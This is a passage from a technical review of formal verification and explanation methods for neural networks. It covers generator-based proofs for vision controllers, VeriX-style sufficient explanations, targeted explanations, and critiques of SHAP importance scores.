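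The researchers could not train a useful classifier for some situations. Their classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes did hardly better than chance. They suggest that the network's late layers discard information that isn't needed for the output. If so, those cars have little effect on the path the network produces. A failed classifier is weak evidence for this, though, since a different one might succeed.

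### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues instead connected an image generator to the network's input. Their controller steers a light aircraft down a runway at 5 metres per second, using pictures shrunk to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels.

The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, each labelled with the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce pictures that a second network, trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, classifies as real. Two further inputs, called latent variables, account for other differences between pictures, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. The researchers then trained a simpler network, which a verifier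 could handle, to imitate the generator.

The generator and the controller can be joined into a single network with four inputs instead of 128. "The aircraft is left of the centre line" then becomes a limit on one of these inputs, and the methods for tracing a controller's motion apply again.

Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the possible steering commands in each. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees reaches a small area near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn.

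This proof covers every picture that the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those pictures match the camera's. To measure this, the researchers used a verifier to find the closest generated picture to each training picture. In the worst case, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. Another generator, trained in a different way, left out large parts of the centre-line dashes, and a proof based on it would not have covered most pictures that show them. But even the better generator was trained on pictures from only 200 metres of one simulated runway. The researchers also excluded the extreme values of the latent variables because they produced pictures with artefacts.

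### From taxiing to emergency braking

Cai and colleagues applied the approach to a car that has to stop behind a stationary vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. When they analysed one time step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, not even for an almost stationary car 60 metres away. The car moves very little in a 0.05-second step, but rounding the result to whole cells could move it forward a full cell every time.

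Cai and colleagues therefore solved for several steps at once. For the taxiing aircraft, analysing two steps at a time reduced the final set of possible positions and headings from 661 cells to 240. For the car, analysing three steps at a time proved 2,669 cells safe, but 3,868 remained undecided.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all the remaining cells. Their program runs simulations from many starting points in each cell to look for collisions. If it finds none, it combines forward and backward bounds, as FABRIC does. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

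| Analysis of the braking system | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey images | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, same generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour images, new generator | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of these collisions would happen with any controller. At full braking, the simulated car slows by about 7.9 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In nearly a third of the grid, a collision is unavoidable. An engineer can learn more about this network from the few hundred other cells where the car crashes.

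For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used a new generator, which they call a stochastic world model. Its latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range, whereas a GAN's latent variables have no such meaning. A witness is therefore a distance, a speed and a set of conditions that a person can understand. The new generator also reproduced unseen frames more accurately than the earlier colour GAN, with 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million.

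They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. The colour result applies to a modified controller, in which they replaced the original vision component, which uses attention layers, with one that is easier to verify. All the images came from a simulator, and there is no proof that the generator matches a real camera.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent variables, so their generator produces only one picture for each state. On four control tasks, this made the bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But the proof covers only one appearance of each scene, so it leaves out changes in light or weather.

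Their training also rewards pictures that make the controller act as it would on the real ones. They kept the weight on this goal low because, as they point out, too much weight produces a generator that fits the controller rather than the camera. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) takes another approach, combining a GAN with statistical bounds, so far for small grey images.

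### Rules about the network's own neurons

A condition on internal neurons can also describe a group of images, without a generator. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network gives this output". *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that finds such rules automatically. The tool runs the network on many images, records the neuron values in one layer and trains a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each path through the tree that fits the training images without error becomes a rule, which Marabou then tries to prove.

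For a classifier of handwritten digits, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule applied to 78% of the test images of a 5. But it uses the last layer, which has one neuron per digit, so it mostly describes a high score for 5 and low scores for the other digits. A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer with 32 neurons, which could reveal more about how the network decides. For this rule, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three, after about 20 minutes in total.

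These proofs also don't cover every input that satisfies a rule. The tool proves the rule only for inputs that keep each pixel and each neuron in the layer within the range it took on the training images that satisfy the rule.

People can't easily interpret conditions on numbered neurons, so researchers have also trained the trees to predict features that people can name. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reports the original results for TaxiNet and for YOLOv4-Tiny, a network that detects objects on the road. In the table, precision is the share of images satisfying a rule that also show the feature, and recall is the share of images showing the feature that also satisfy the rule.

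| Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft left of the centre line | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Aircraft on the centre line | 6 | 14% | 46% |
| Centre line visible | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| Centre line not visible | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| Pedestrian present | 25 | 70% | 35% |
| No pedestrian | 14 | 77% | 22% |

The rule for "left of the centre line" is short and fairly reliable, but the rule for pedestrians is not. A proof that used the pedestrian rule as an input condition would leave out about two thirds of the test pictures with a pedestrian. No verifier can prove that such a rule identifies pedestrians, because that depends on human labels.

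Formica and colleagues could not repeat the experiments exactly because Boeing's images and the original code were not public. They rewrote the program and applied it to handwritten digits and images of lymphoma. Average precision rose above 99%, while recall for individual features ranged from 29% to 90% on the first two networks they tested. Their features were classes these networks had learned to recognise, or groups of those classes, so the late layers should separate them well. It remains unclear whether the method works as well for a feature the network was never trained to report, such as a shadow on the runway.

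Even imperfect rules can serve as warnings. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes using rules from TaxiNet to detect images on which the network is likely to be wrong.

### Conditions written in words

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids labelling images for each feature by using CLIP, a model trained to judge how well a caption fits an image. CLIP converts captions and images into lists of 512 numbers that can be compared directly. The average of the lists for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" represents the concept "metallic".

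The researchers examined a ResNet18 that sorts images into ten classes and represents each image by 512 numbers just before its last layer. They fitted a linear function that converts these numbers into CLIP's. They could then write conditions such as "if the network predicts a truck, wheels fit the image better than ears". The verifier searches for a violation, which is a set of 512 numbers that the last layer classifies as a truck although ears fit at least as well as wheels. The whole query is linear, so a solver needs only seconds.

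Mangal and colleagues first allowed each of the 512 numbers to vary over the range seen on images that the network classified as trucks. Many conditions failed. The violation was smallest for "rectangular" over "patterned" and large for "wheels" over "coloured eyes". Smaller regions reduced the violations, but some regions without violations contained only one image.

A violation doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the network, since there may be no photograph that produces those 512 numbers. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to such meaningless inputs, and note that nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic inputs mathematically. The result also depends on how well CLIP represents the concepts and on the translation, which accounted for about 79% of the variation on test images. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025)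 uses similar comparisons between concepts to find faults and check a network while it runs.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP itself, to predict when it correctly tells trucks from cars. Their best rule for correct answers was right on every training image it applied to, but only 67% of the time on test images. They had 497 images for training and testing together, with 263,168 neuron values per image, so a decision tree could easily find patterns that arose by chance. They did not try to prove these rules.

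### Compared with a map of important pixels

An attribution map uses a real photograph and the whole network, and it needs no generator or learned definition of "pedestrian". A person can see at once whether the highlighted pixels lie on the road or in the sky. Geng and colleagues compute the map by sliding a blank patch across the picture and measuring how much the controller's action changes. A pixel's score is the average change over all the patch positions that cover it.

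Such a map applies to one photograph. Even if a hundred maps highlight the pedestrian, the network may ignore the pedestrian in the next picture. A map of a right bend can show that the network responds to the road's edge, but not whether any right bend would make it steer left. The pixel-level explanations of a taxiing network in *VeriX* (2022) come with proofs, but each proof also covers only one picture.

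Geng and colleagues use their maps to train the generator, giving more weight to errors in highly scored pixels. The generator therefore learns to reproduce the parts of the scene that affect the controller and can be less accurate elsewhere. This works as long as the scores identify all the pixels that matter. The patches test one small area at a time, so they can miss an object whose parts each have little effect alone. If the generator then draws that object badly, the verifier may prove the controller safe without checking a realistic image of the object.

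## Which pixels are enough to fix a decision: digits, road signs and a taxiing aircraft

A verifier can also start from one picture and find a set of pixels that is enough to fix the network's decision. For the two-sensor smoke alarm, four queries covered every possible set of features. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 2^784 possible sets of pixels, a number 237 digits long, so a program has to find a good set without trying them all.

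### Freeing one feature at a time

Take an input x, a set of features A and a largest permitted change, epsilon. A is a sufficient explanation within this region if the network makes the same decision for every input x′ that meets two conditions:

- x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each feature i in A
- |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ epsilon for each feature i outside A

For a network that outputs a measurement instead of a label, "the same decision" means the output changes by no more than a chosen tolerance.

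Checking whether a set of features is enough to fix a decision takes the same kind of query that verifiers already answer when they test whether small changes can alter a decision. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, therefore propose computing explanations with ordinary robustness tools. Their example is a classifier with three features that outputs 1 if x1 lies between 0 and 2 and 4x1 is at least x2 + x3, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), it outputs 1.

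Suppose every feature can change by at most 0.45. Then x1 stays between 0.55 and 1.45, and only the second condition can fail. The margin 4x1 − x2 − x3 is 2 at the original input, and the output changes if the margin falls below 0. Freeing x1 can lower it by up to 1.8, while freeing either x2 or x3 can lower it by up to 0.45.

The deletion algorithm finds a sufficient explanation in one pass:

1. Fix every feature at its present value.
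2. Free one feature, so that it can vary by epsilon together with all the features that are already free. Ask the verifier whether any such input gets a different decision.
3. If the query is unsatisfiable, leave the feature free. If there is a witness, fix the feature again and save the witness.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn.

The program tries the inputs in the order x1, x2, x3. When it frees x1, the margin can fall only to 0.2, so x1 stays free. Also freeing x2 produces the witness (0.55, 1.45, 1), where the margin is −0.25, so the program fixes x2 again. Freeing x3 instead produces (0.55, 1, 1.45), with the same margin, so the program fixes x3 too. The explanation is {x2, x3}.

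This set is sufficient because the last unsatisfiable query covered exactly the features that are still free. It is also minimal because freeing more features later only adds inputs to the region. Any earlier witness stays in the region, so the program doesn't have to try a fixed feature again.

The saved witnesses are also useful as counterfactuals, nearby inputs that get a different decision. The program collects one for every feature in the explanation. If the verifier returns "unknown" for a feature, the program fixes that feature too. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be larger than necessary.

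### Why the order matters

If the same program tries to free the inputs in the order x2, x3, x1, it returns a different explanation, {x1}. Freeing x2 and x3 together uses up only 0.9 of the margin, so both stay free. Freeing x1 as well produces the witness (0.55, 1.45, 1.45), so the program fixes x1.

Both {x1} and {x2, x3} are minimal, since the empty set, {x2} and {x3} are each not enough. Only {x1} is minimum, and the deletion algorithm isn't guaranteed to find it.

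The example also shows why the program has to check features together. Any one of the three can vary by 0.45 without changing the output, so a program that tested them separately would free all three and return the empty set. That is wrong, because changing all three at once changes the output. An image can contain hundreds of pixels that don't affect the decision when changed one at a time but do when changed together.

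A good order starts by freeing the features that use up the least margin. For this classifier, the formula gives that order directly. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so a program has to estimate the order. A poor estimate makes the explanation larger but can't make it false, because the verifier still checks every step.

### A handwritten 2, road signs and a taxiway

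*VeriX* applies the deletion algorithm to images, with Marabou as the verifier. To order the pixels, the program replaces one at a time, either with black or with its inverted brightness, and measures how much the network's confidence in its answer falls. It first frees the pixels that cause the smallest drop.

| | Handwritten digits | Road signs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels per image | 784 | 1,024 |
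| Largest change (share of the brightness range) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Pixels in the explanation, sensitivity order | 181 | 357 |
| Pixels in the explanation, random order | 294 | 384 |
| Seconds per image, sensitivity order | 175 | 854 |

The digit network has two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs and classifies 92% of test images correctly. For a handwritten 2, the explanation contains white pixels from the stroke and also black pixels from the background. The developers interpret this to mean that the network needs the white pixels at the bottom to distinguish the 2 from a 7, and the black pixels on the left and in the middle to rule out a 0 or a 3.

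They offer this only as an intuition. For a handwritten 1, they coloured each pixel in the explanation according to whether the network read its actual witness as an 8, a 5 or a 2. The colour of a background pixel therefore shows a digit that the pixel helps to rule out. It shows only one because the verifier stops at the first witness it finds, so the pixel may help to rule out other digits too.

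The road-sign network distinguishes the ten most common signs in a German collection, using convolutional layers, which process small neighbouring areas of the image. Its explanations lie almost entirely inside the signs, for example on the arrow of "keep right" and the number on a speed limit sign. For "road work" and "no passing", which show dark shapes on white, the essential pixels are in the white area.

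The proof covers only changes of up to 0.5% in the other pixels, about one brightness level out of 255. Replacing the trees behind a sign with a wall would change those pixels far more, so the proof doesn't show that this network ignores the scenery around a sign.

The third network, a version of TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line using 27 by 54 grey pixels. Its average error on test pictures is 0.82 metres. The pixels in the explanations lie mainly along the centre line and the outline of a more distant line. Some explanations also include an area at the bottom of the picture that contains no line. The developers suggest that the network has to check whether the centre line is present there, just as the digit network checks that parts of the background are black.

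They also suggest that modest changes in brightness, such as those caused by weather, would leave the estimate acceptable. The proof supports this only if the pixels in the explanation keep exactly their present values, but a cloud would darken the lines along with the rest of the image.

Most queries take well under a second on the simplest networks, but every pixel requires at least one. With epsilon at 3%, explaining a small convolutional network's decision took about 1.4 hours for a digit, 2.4 hours for a taxiway picture and 3.6 hours for a road sign.

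### Smaller explanations and a warning signal

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which changes three parts of this procedure.

The first change in VeriX+ is the order in which it checks pixels. The original program ranks pixels by how much the network's output changes when each one is blacked out or inverted, although the explanation allows only small changes. VeriX+ instead lets each pixel vary by up to epsilon and computes a lower bound on the score of the network's chosen label. It checks the pixels with the highest bounds first.

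The second change is to free pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that half of the pixels can vary together, the program doesn't need to query them individually. Otherwise, it splits the batch and tries again. For a given order, this produces the same explanation as testing the pixels one by one.

Finally, VeriX+ checks the most likely rival label first. A single witness is enough to fix a pixel, so if this check finds one, VeriX+ can skip the queries for the remaining labels.

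| Network | Pixels, VeriX | Pixels, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 187 | 180 | 92 | 28 |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 | 101 | 439 | 42 |
| Road signs, convolutional | 569 | 356 | 1,898 | 251 |
| Small colour photographs, convolutional | 665 | 554 | 1,617 | 371 |

The explanations for digits hardly shrank, perhaps because they were already close to the minimum. The explanations for the photographs still contain more than half of the 1,024 pixels.

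Wu and colleagues also found that the size of an explanation can help detect wrong decisions, without anyone having to look at the explanation itself. On ordinary digits, the average explanation had 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. This is probably because wrongly classified images tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so the program can free fewer pixels before the decision could change.

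A simple classifier was trained to detect the network's errors from the size of the explanation and the network's confidence. On a test set drawn from equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it was correct for 82% of the digits and 73% of the road signs. Errors are rarer in practice. If 6% of the network's answers were wrong, and the classifier flagged 82% of them and cleared 82% of the right answers, only about a quarter of its warnings would concern real errors.

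Explanation size worked better for detecting unfamiliar images. The researchers gave a digit network grey, cropped versions of road signs and photographs, which it could only classify as digits. A randomly chosen road sign had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 98% of the time, and a randomly chosen photograph did about 93% of the time. Explanation size separated unfamiliar images from digits better than the network's confidence did. But confidence is available immediately, while computing an explanation takes most of a minute even for this small network.

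### From "why" to "why not"

The witnesses from the deletion algorithm show ways to change a decision, so they also contain information about contrastive explanations. Ignatiev and others proved that the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive explanation. Computer scientists call such a set a minimal hitting set. The idea goes back to Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

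*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the two kinds of explanation with a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The user skips long texts, reads short texts in new threads, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. The tree therefore predicts "read" for a short text by a known author in a new thread.

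They wrongly conclude from the tree that "short" and "new thread" form the only sufficient explanation. "Short" and "known author" are also enough, because the user reads short texts by known authors in either kind of thread. This explanation is easy to miss because the tree checks the thread first and never reaches the author.

Changing the length alone can alter the prediction, and so can changing the thread and the author together. A minimal sufficient explanation must include at least one feature from each of these contrastive explanations, so there are two, length with thread and length with author.

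To prove this, suppose a set of features H overlaps every contrastive explanation. If changing the features outside H could change the decision, those features would include a contrastive explanation that doesn't overlap H, which contradicts the assumption. So H is sufficient. Every sufficient set also overlaps every contrastive explanation, so the sufficient sets are exactly the sets with this property, and the minimal sets of each kind are the same too. Huang and Marques-Silva show that the result also holds when features can change only within a given distance.

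This suggests a way to find a minimum explanation. The program proposes the smallest set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation found so far. If the verifier finds a witness, the program reduces the changed features to a new contrastive explanation, adds it to the list and repeats. If the query is unsatisfiable, the proposed set is sufficient, and no smaller set can be, because it would miss at least one contrastive explanation on the list.

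For the classifier with three features, the first proposal is the empty set. The witness shows that changing all three features can change the output, and the program reduces them to {x1, x2}. It might next propose {x2}, which leads to a second contrastive explanation, {x1, x3}. The smallest set that overlaps both is {x1}, and the verifier confirms that it is enough to fix the decision. For images, the list of contrastive explanations can become very long, and the VeriX paper describes methods of this kind as requiring too much computation for large networks.

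### Asking about one dangerous mistake

A sufficient explanation has to rule out every other label, including those that would be harmless mistakes. A driver may care much more about whether a car could read a stop sign as a speed limit of 60 than as "no passing". But if the image is closer to "no passing" than to the speed limit, the pixels that prevent the harmless mistake can make up most of the explanation.

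The simplest remedy is to check only whether the "60" label can win, rather than whether any other label can. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, note that the definition of a contrastive explanation is easy to adapt in this way. Any set that rules out all other labels also rules out "60", so at least one minimal set for the narrower query is no larger than that set. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, go further for logical formulas and define explanations that compare the causes of the actual outcome with those of the alternative.

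In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) instead use a program called ViTaX, which has the user name the dangerous label. The program ranks the pixels by the gradient of that label's score, most sensitive first. It then looks for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all vary by epsilon at once without the dangerous label's score reaching the correct label's score.

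Binary search keeps the number of queries small. With 16 features, the program might find that changing all 16 is unsafe, changing the first eight is also unsafe, and changing the first four is safe. If it then finds that changing the first six is unsafe and changing the first five is safe, it returns the first five. An image with 784 pixels needs about ten queries.

The result is the reverse of a sufficient explanation, because the highlighted pixels may change while all the others stay fixed. It supports statements such as "even if these pixels change by 10%, the network will not read this stop sign as 60", although the network might still read the sign as something else. For one handwritten 7, the program ruled out a change to 9 but could not show that 8 would still rank below 9.

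ViTaX's pictures are easier to interpret than many of VeriX's. For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" as the target, ViTaX highlights the side of the arrow's shaft where the head of a right-turn arrow would appear. For a handwritten 4 with 9 as the target, it highlights the gap at the top that a 9 would close.

On road signs, ViTaX returned an average of 31 pixels in 47 seconds, while VeriX returned 765 in 26 minutes on the same network. The two programs count opposite things, although Wang and colleagues treat the smaller number as an advantage. A smaller VeriX set means that the decision depends on less of the image, whereas a smaller ViTaX set means that the verifier could prove less. An empty ViTaX set means that changing even the most sensitive pixel might be dangerous. When the researchers replaced an exact verifier with a less precise one on the same small digit network, ViTaX's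 average fell from 130 pixels to 111.

The highlighted pixels aren't enough to preserve the decision either. In another test on road signs, the researchers kept these pixels and replaced the others with pixels from images with the dangerous label. The network switched to that label about 30% of the time.

### How the answer depends on epsilon

Someone has to choose epsilon, and a different choice can produce a different explanation for the same decision. The three-feature classifier has six different sets of answers for the input (1, 1, 1).

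| Largest change per feature | Minimal sufficient explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | the empty set | none |
| Above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} | {x1, x2, x3} |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {x1}, {x2, x3} | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} |
| Above 0.5, up to 1 | {x1} | {x1} |
| Above 1, up to 2 | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} | {x1}, {x2, x3} |
| Above 2 | {x1, x2, x3} | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} |

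In the first row, no permitted change alters the decision, a special case that *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) singles out. As the permitted distance epsilon grows, the number of sufficient explanations for Huang and Marques-Silva's own classifier falls from three to two and then to one, contrary to their remark that it never falls. However, a set that is sufficient for one epsilon is also sufficient for every smaller epsilon, though it may no longer be minimal.

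The same happens with images. With epsilon at 1%, VeriX's explanation for a handwritten 0 contained no pixels, because no change of that size could alter the decision. As epsilon rose towards 100%, more pixels had to stay fixed. In tests by Wang and colleagues, which allowed road-sign pixels to change by about 10%, VeriX's explanation included 765 of the 784 pixels, so it was correct but hardly narrowed down which pixels mattered.

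The VeriX paper suggests showing several values of epsilon in one picture by colouring each pixel according to the largest epsilon at which the program could free it. For the handwritten 0, the colours show the outline of the digit. This avoids relying on one arbitrary number, but it requires a separate explanation for every value of epsilon and still doesn't establish how much change is realistic. An engineer could choose epsilon based on measurements, such as the noise of a particular camera.

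### Whether hundreds of pixels help a person

Even with a sensible epsilon, the program returns only one explanation, and there may be very many. Suppose fixing any 10 of 20 pixels guarantees a decision, but fixing fewer does not. Then there are 184,756 minimal explanations of 10 pixels each, and the 10 pixels that one explanation leaves out form another.

The VeriX paper proposes size as a rough guide to which explanation to trust, since the smaller explanations in its tests also looked more sensible. But a small explanation can leave out a second, independent reason for the decision. Marking the pixels that belong to every explanation would be more informative. These are exactly the pixels that can change the decision on their own, so the verifier can find them with one query per pixel. In the example with 20 pixels, no pixel belongs to every explanation, so the user would know that the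 highlighted set is only one of several.

Explanations can also be long, and one with 181 pixels covers almost a quarter of a digit image. Huang and Marques-Silva call explanation size a challenge for the whole field, because people can't reason with many concepts at once. This is less of a problem for pictures than for tables, since a person can recognise an arrow without considering each pixel. The scattered background pixels of the handwritten 2 don't form a recognisable shape, so a user would probably need the witnesses to make sense of them.

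A user also needs to know what a feature's presence in an explanation, or absence from it, implies. The VeriX paper describes a network that diagnoses skin diseases. If a sufficient explanation contains only features of the patient's lesions, no permitted change in skin tone can alter this diagnosis while those features stay the same. This would be valuable evidence against one form of bias for that patient, but it doesn't show that skin tone is irrelevant for a patient with slightly different lesions. If a minimal explanation includes skin tone, changing skin tone together with some of the features outside the explanation can alter the diagnosis. A doctor could examine the saved witness, which is an example of such a change.

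The evaluations of VeriX, VeriX+ and ViTaX measured explanation size, computing time and the network's response to altered images, but not whether people understood the network better. Wu and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the explanations are useful to people, and Wang and colleagues call for studies of whether their explanations help experts check a model and decide how far to trust it. One such study could show people an explanation and ask them to predict the network's answer for an altered picture. Comparing their predictions with those of people who saw only the original picture would show whether the highlighted pixels helped.

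## When an importance score contradicts the verifier

Attribution methods also identify important features, and their results can conflict with the verifier's. Since a decision can have several sufficient explanations, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient explanation and irrelevant if it belongs to none. The relevant features are also exactly those that belong to at least one contrastive explanation.

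The two approaches agree on the smoke alarm at (0.2, 0.2), where both sensors are relevant and SHAP gives them equal positive scores, but they disagree on some other classifiers.

### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) presents a classifier with four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. The classifier is like an alarm with three sensors and a mute switch, x1.

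| x2, x3, x4 | Output if x1 = 0 | Output if x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Holding the three sensors at 0 guarantees this output for either setting of the mute switch, and letting any one of them vary allows an alarm. The only minimal sufficient explanation is therefore {x2, x3, x4}, and x1 is irrelevant.

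The next table shows how to compute the SHAP scores for x1 and x2 when all 16 inputs are equally likely. Each row compares the expected output before and after the feature's value is known.

| Feature | Already known | Before | After | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | nothing | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/64 |
| x1 | one sensor (3 cases) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 each | 3/48 |
| x1 | two sensors (3 cases) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 each | 3/48 |
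| x1 | all three sensors | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x2 | nothing | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| x2 | x1 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/96 |
| x2 | one other sensor, with or without x1 (4 cases) | no change | no change | 1/12 each | 0 |
| x2 | x3 and x4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 | −1/48 |
| x2 | x1, x3 and x4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/8 |

The contributions for x1 add up to 11/64, or about 0.172. Those for x2 add up to −23/192, or about −0.120, and x3 and x4 have the same score as x2 by symmetry. The mute switch, x1, therefore has the largest absolute score even though it is irrelevant.

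Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such conflicts are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features at each of the 16 possible inputs.

| Conflict | Functions with at least one such input | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
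| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

They emphasise the percentages of functions, which are much higher because a function counts if just one of its 16 inputs is bad. The last column is more informative for someone explaining a single decision. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables that nobody would train a model to compute, so neither column predicts how often SHAP misranks features in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem occurs in Boolean functions with any number of variables, not just four.

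### What an average over inputs measures

A defender of SHAP can reply that the score for the mute switch is correct, because Lundberg and Lee designed the scores to describe what moves an output away from the average, while relevance concerns what guarantees the output. Learning that the mute is off doubles the chance of an alarm, from 3/16 to 3/8, so its score is positive. The sensors have negative scores because their readings make an alarm less likely.

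Marques-Silva and Huang reject this use of the signs, since x1 plays no part in fixing the output at 0 or in changing it. They also found that in 11.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one with the same sign. But relevance also leaves out how close the alarm is to going off. The mute switch affects this, because one sensor is enough to set off the alarm when the mute is off and no combination of sensors can when it is on, yet the switch belongs to no explanation at (0, 0, 0, 0).

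*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives another example, in which the scores are harder to defend. Its model has two features and outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs −0.5 when x2 = 0 and 1.5 when x2 = 1. At the input (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant.

The average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 if only x1 is known, 1.25 if only x2 is known, and 1 if both are known. Learning x1 first adds 0.25 and learning it second subtracts 0.25, so its score, the average of the two, is 0. Learning x2 first adds 0.5 and learning it second adds nothing, so its score is 0.25. A user who reads the scores as importance for this prediction would ignore the one feature that determines it. In a 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues describe the same reversal in a continuous function, so it is not limited to models with sudden jumps.

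In the same model, x1 has nonzero scores at other inputs, 0.5 at (1, 0) and −0.5 at (0, 0). *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves the general result that a feature's scores are zero at every input exactly when the function ignores the feature. "Every input" here includes all combinations of the features' individual values, even combinations that never occur in the data.

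This condition matters because scientists often average the absolute scores over their data and discard features with low averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a function on ring-shaped data that depends on its first feature, even though that feature scores zero at every data point. The usual form of SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, so it evaluates the function at points off the ring, where the function's values can be chosen to cancel the feature's effect. Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores solves the problem. Their result supports using SHAP to summarize a whole model, but not to explain a single decision.

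### What the corrected scores restore

The Shapley formula needs a value function, which assigns a number to every set of known features. SHAP uses the model's expected output given those features. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the misleading scores solely to this choice of value function.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, in a revised version of Marques-Silva and Huang's paper, shows how much the choice can matter. In its example, a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from rural households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, yet it has an importance score of 0, while her household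 scores 0.08 and her field of study scores −0.5.

If the predictions for arts students without honours change from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status then has the highest score, 0.28, even though nothing has changed for honours students. The ranking for this student therefore depends on the model's predictions for quite different people.

Létoffé and colleagues propose two main corrections in their 2024 paper. The milder one replaces the expected output with the probability that the decision stays the same. Predictions of 4 and 7 then count only as "different from 1", so their size no longer affects the scores, and the method also works for labels that aren't numbers. Honours status scores 0.5 in both versions of the student model, and the other two features score 0.

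This correction doesn't fix the scores for the four-feature alarm. The alarm has only two possible outputs, so the probability of the same decision carries the same information as the expected output, and the scores only change sign. The stricter correction gives a set the value 1 if it is a sufficient explanation and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the alarm, the three sensors score 1/3 each and the mute switch scores 0.

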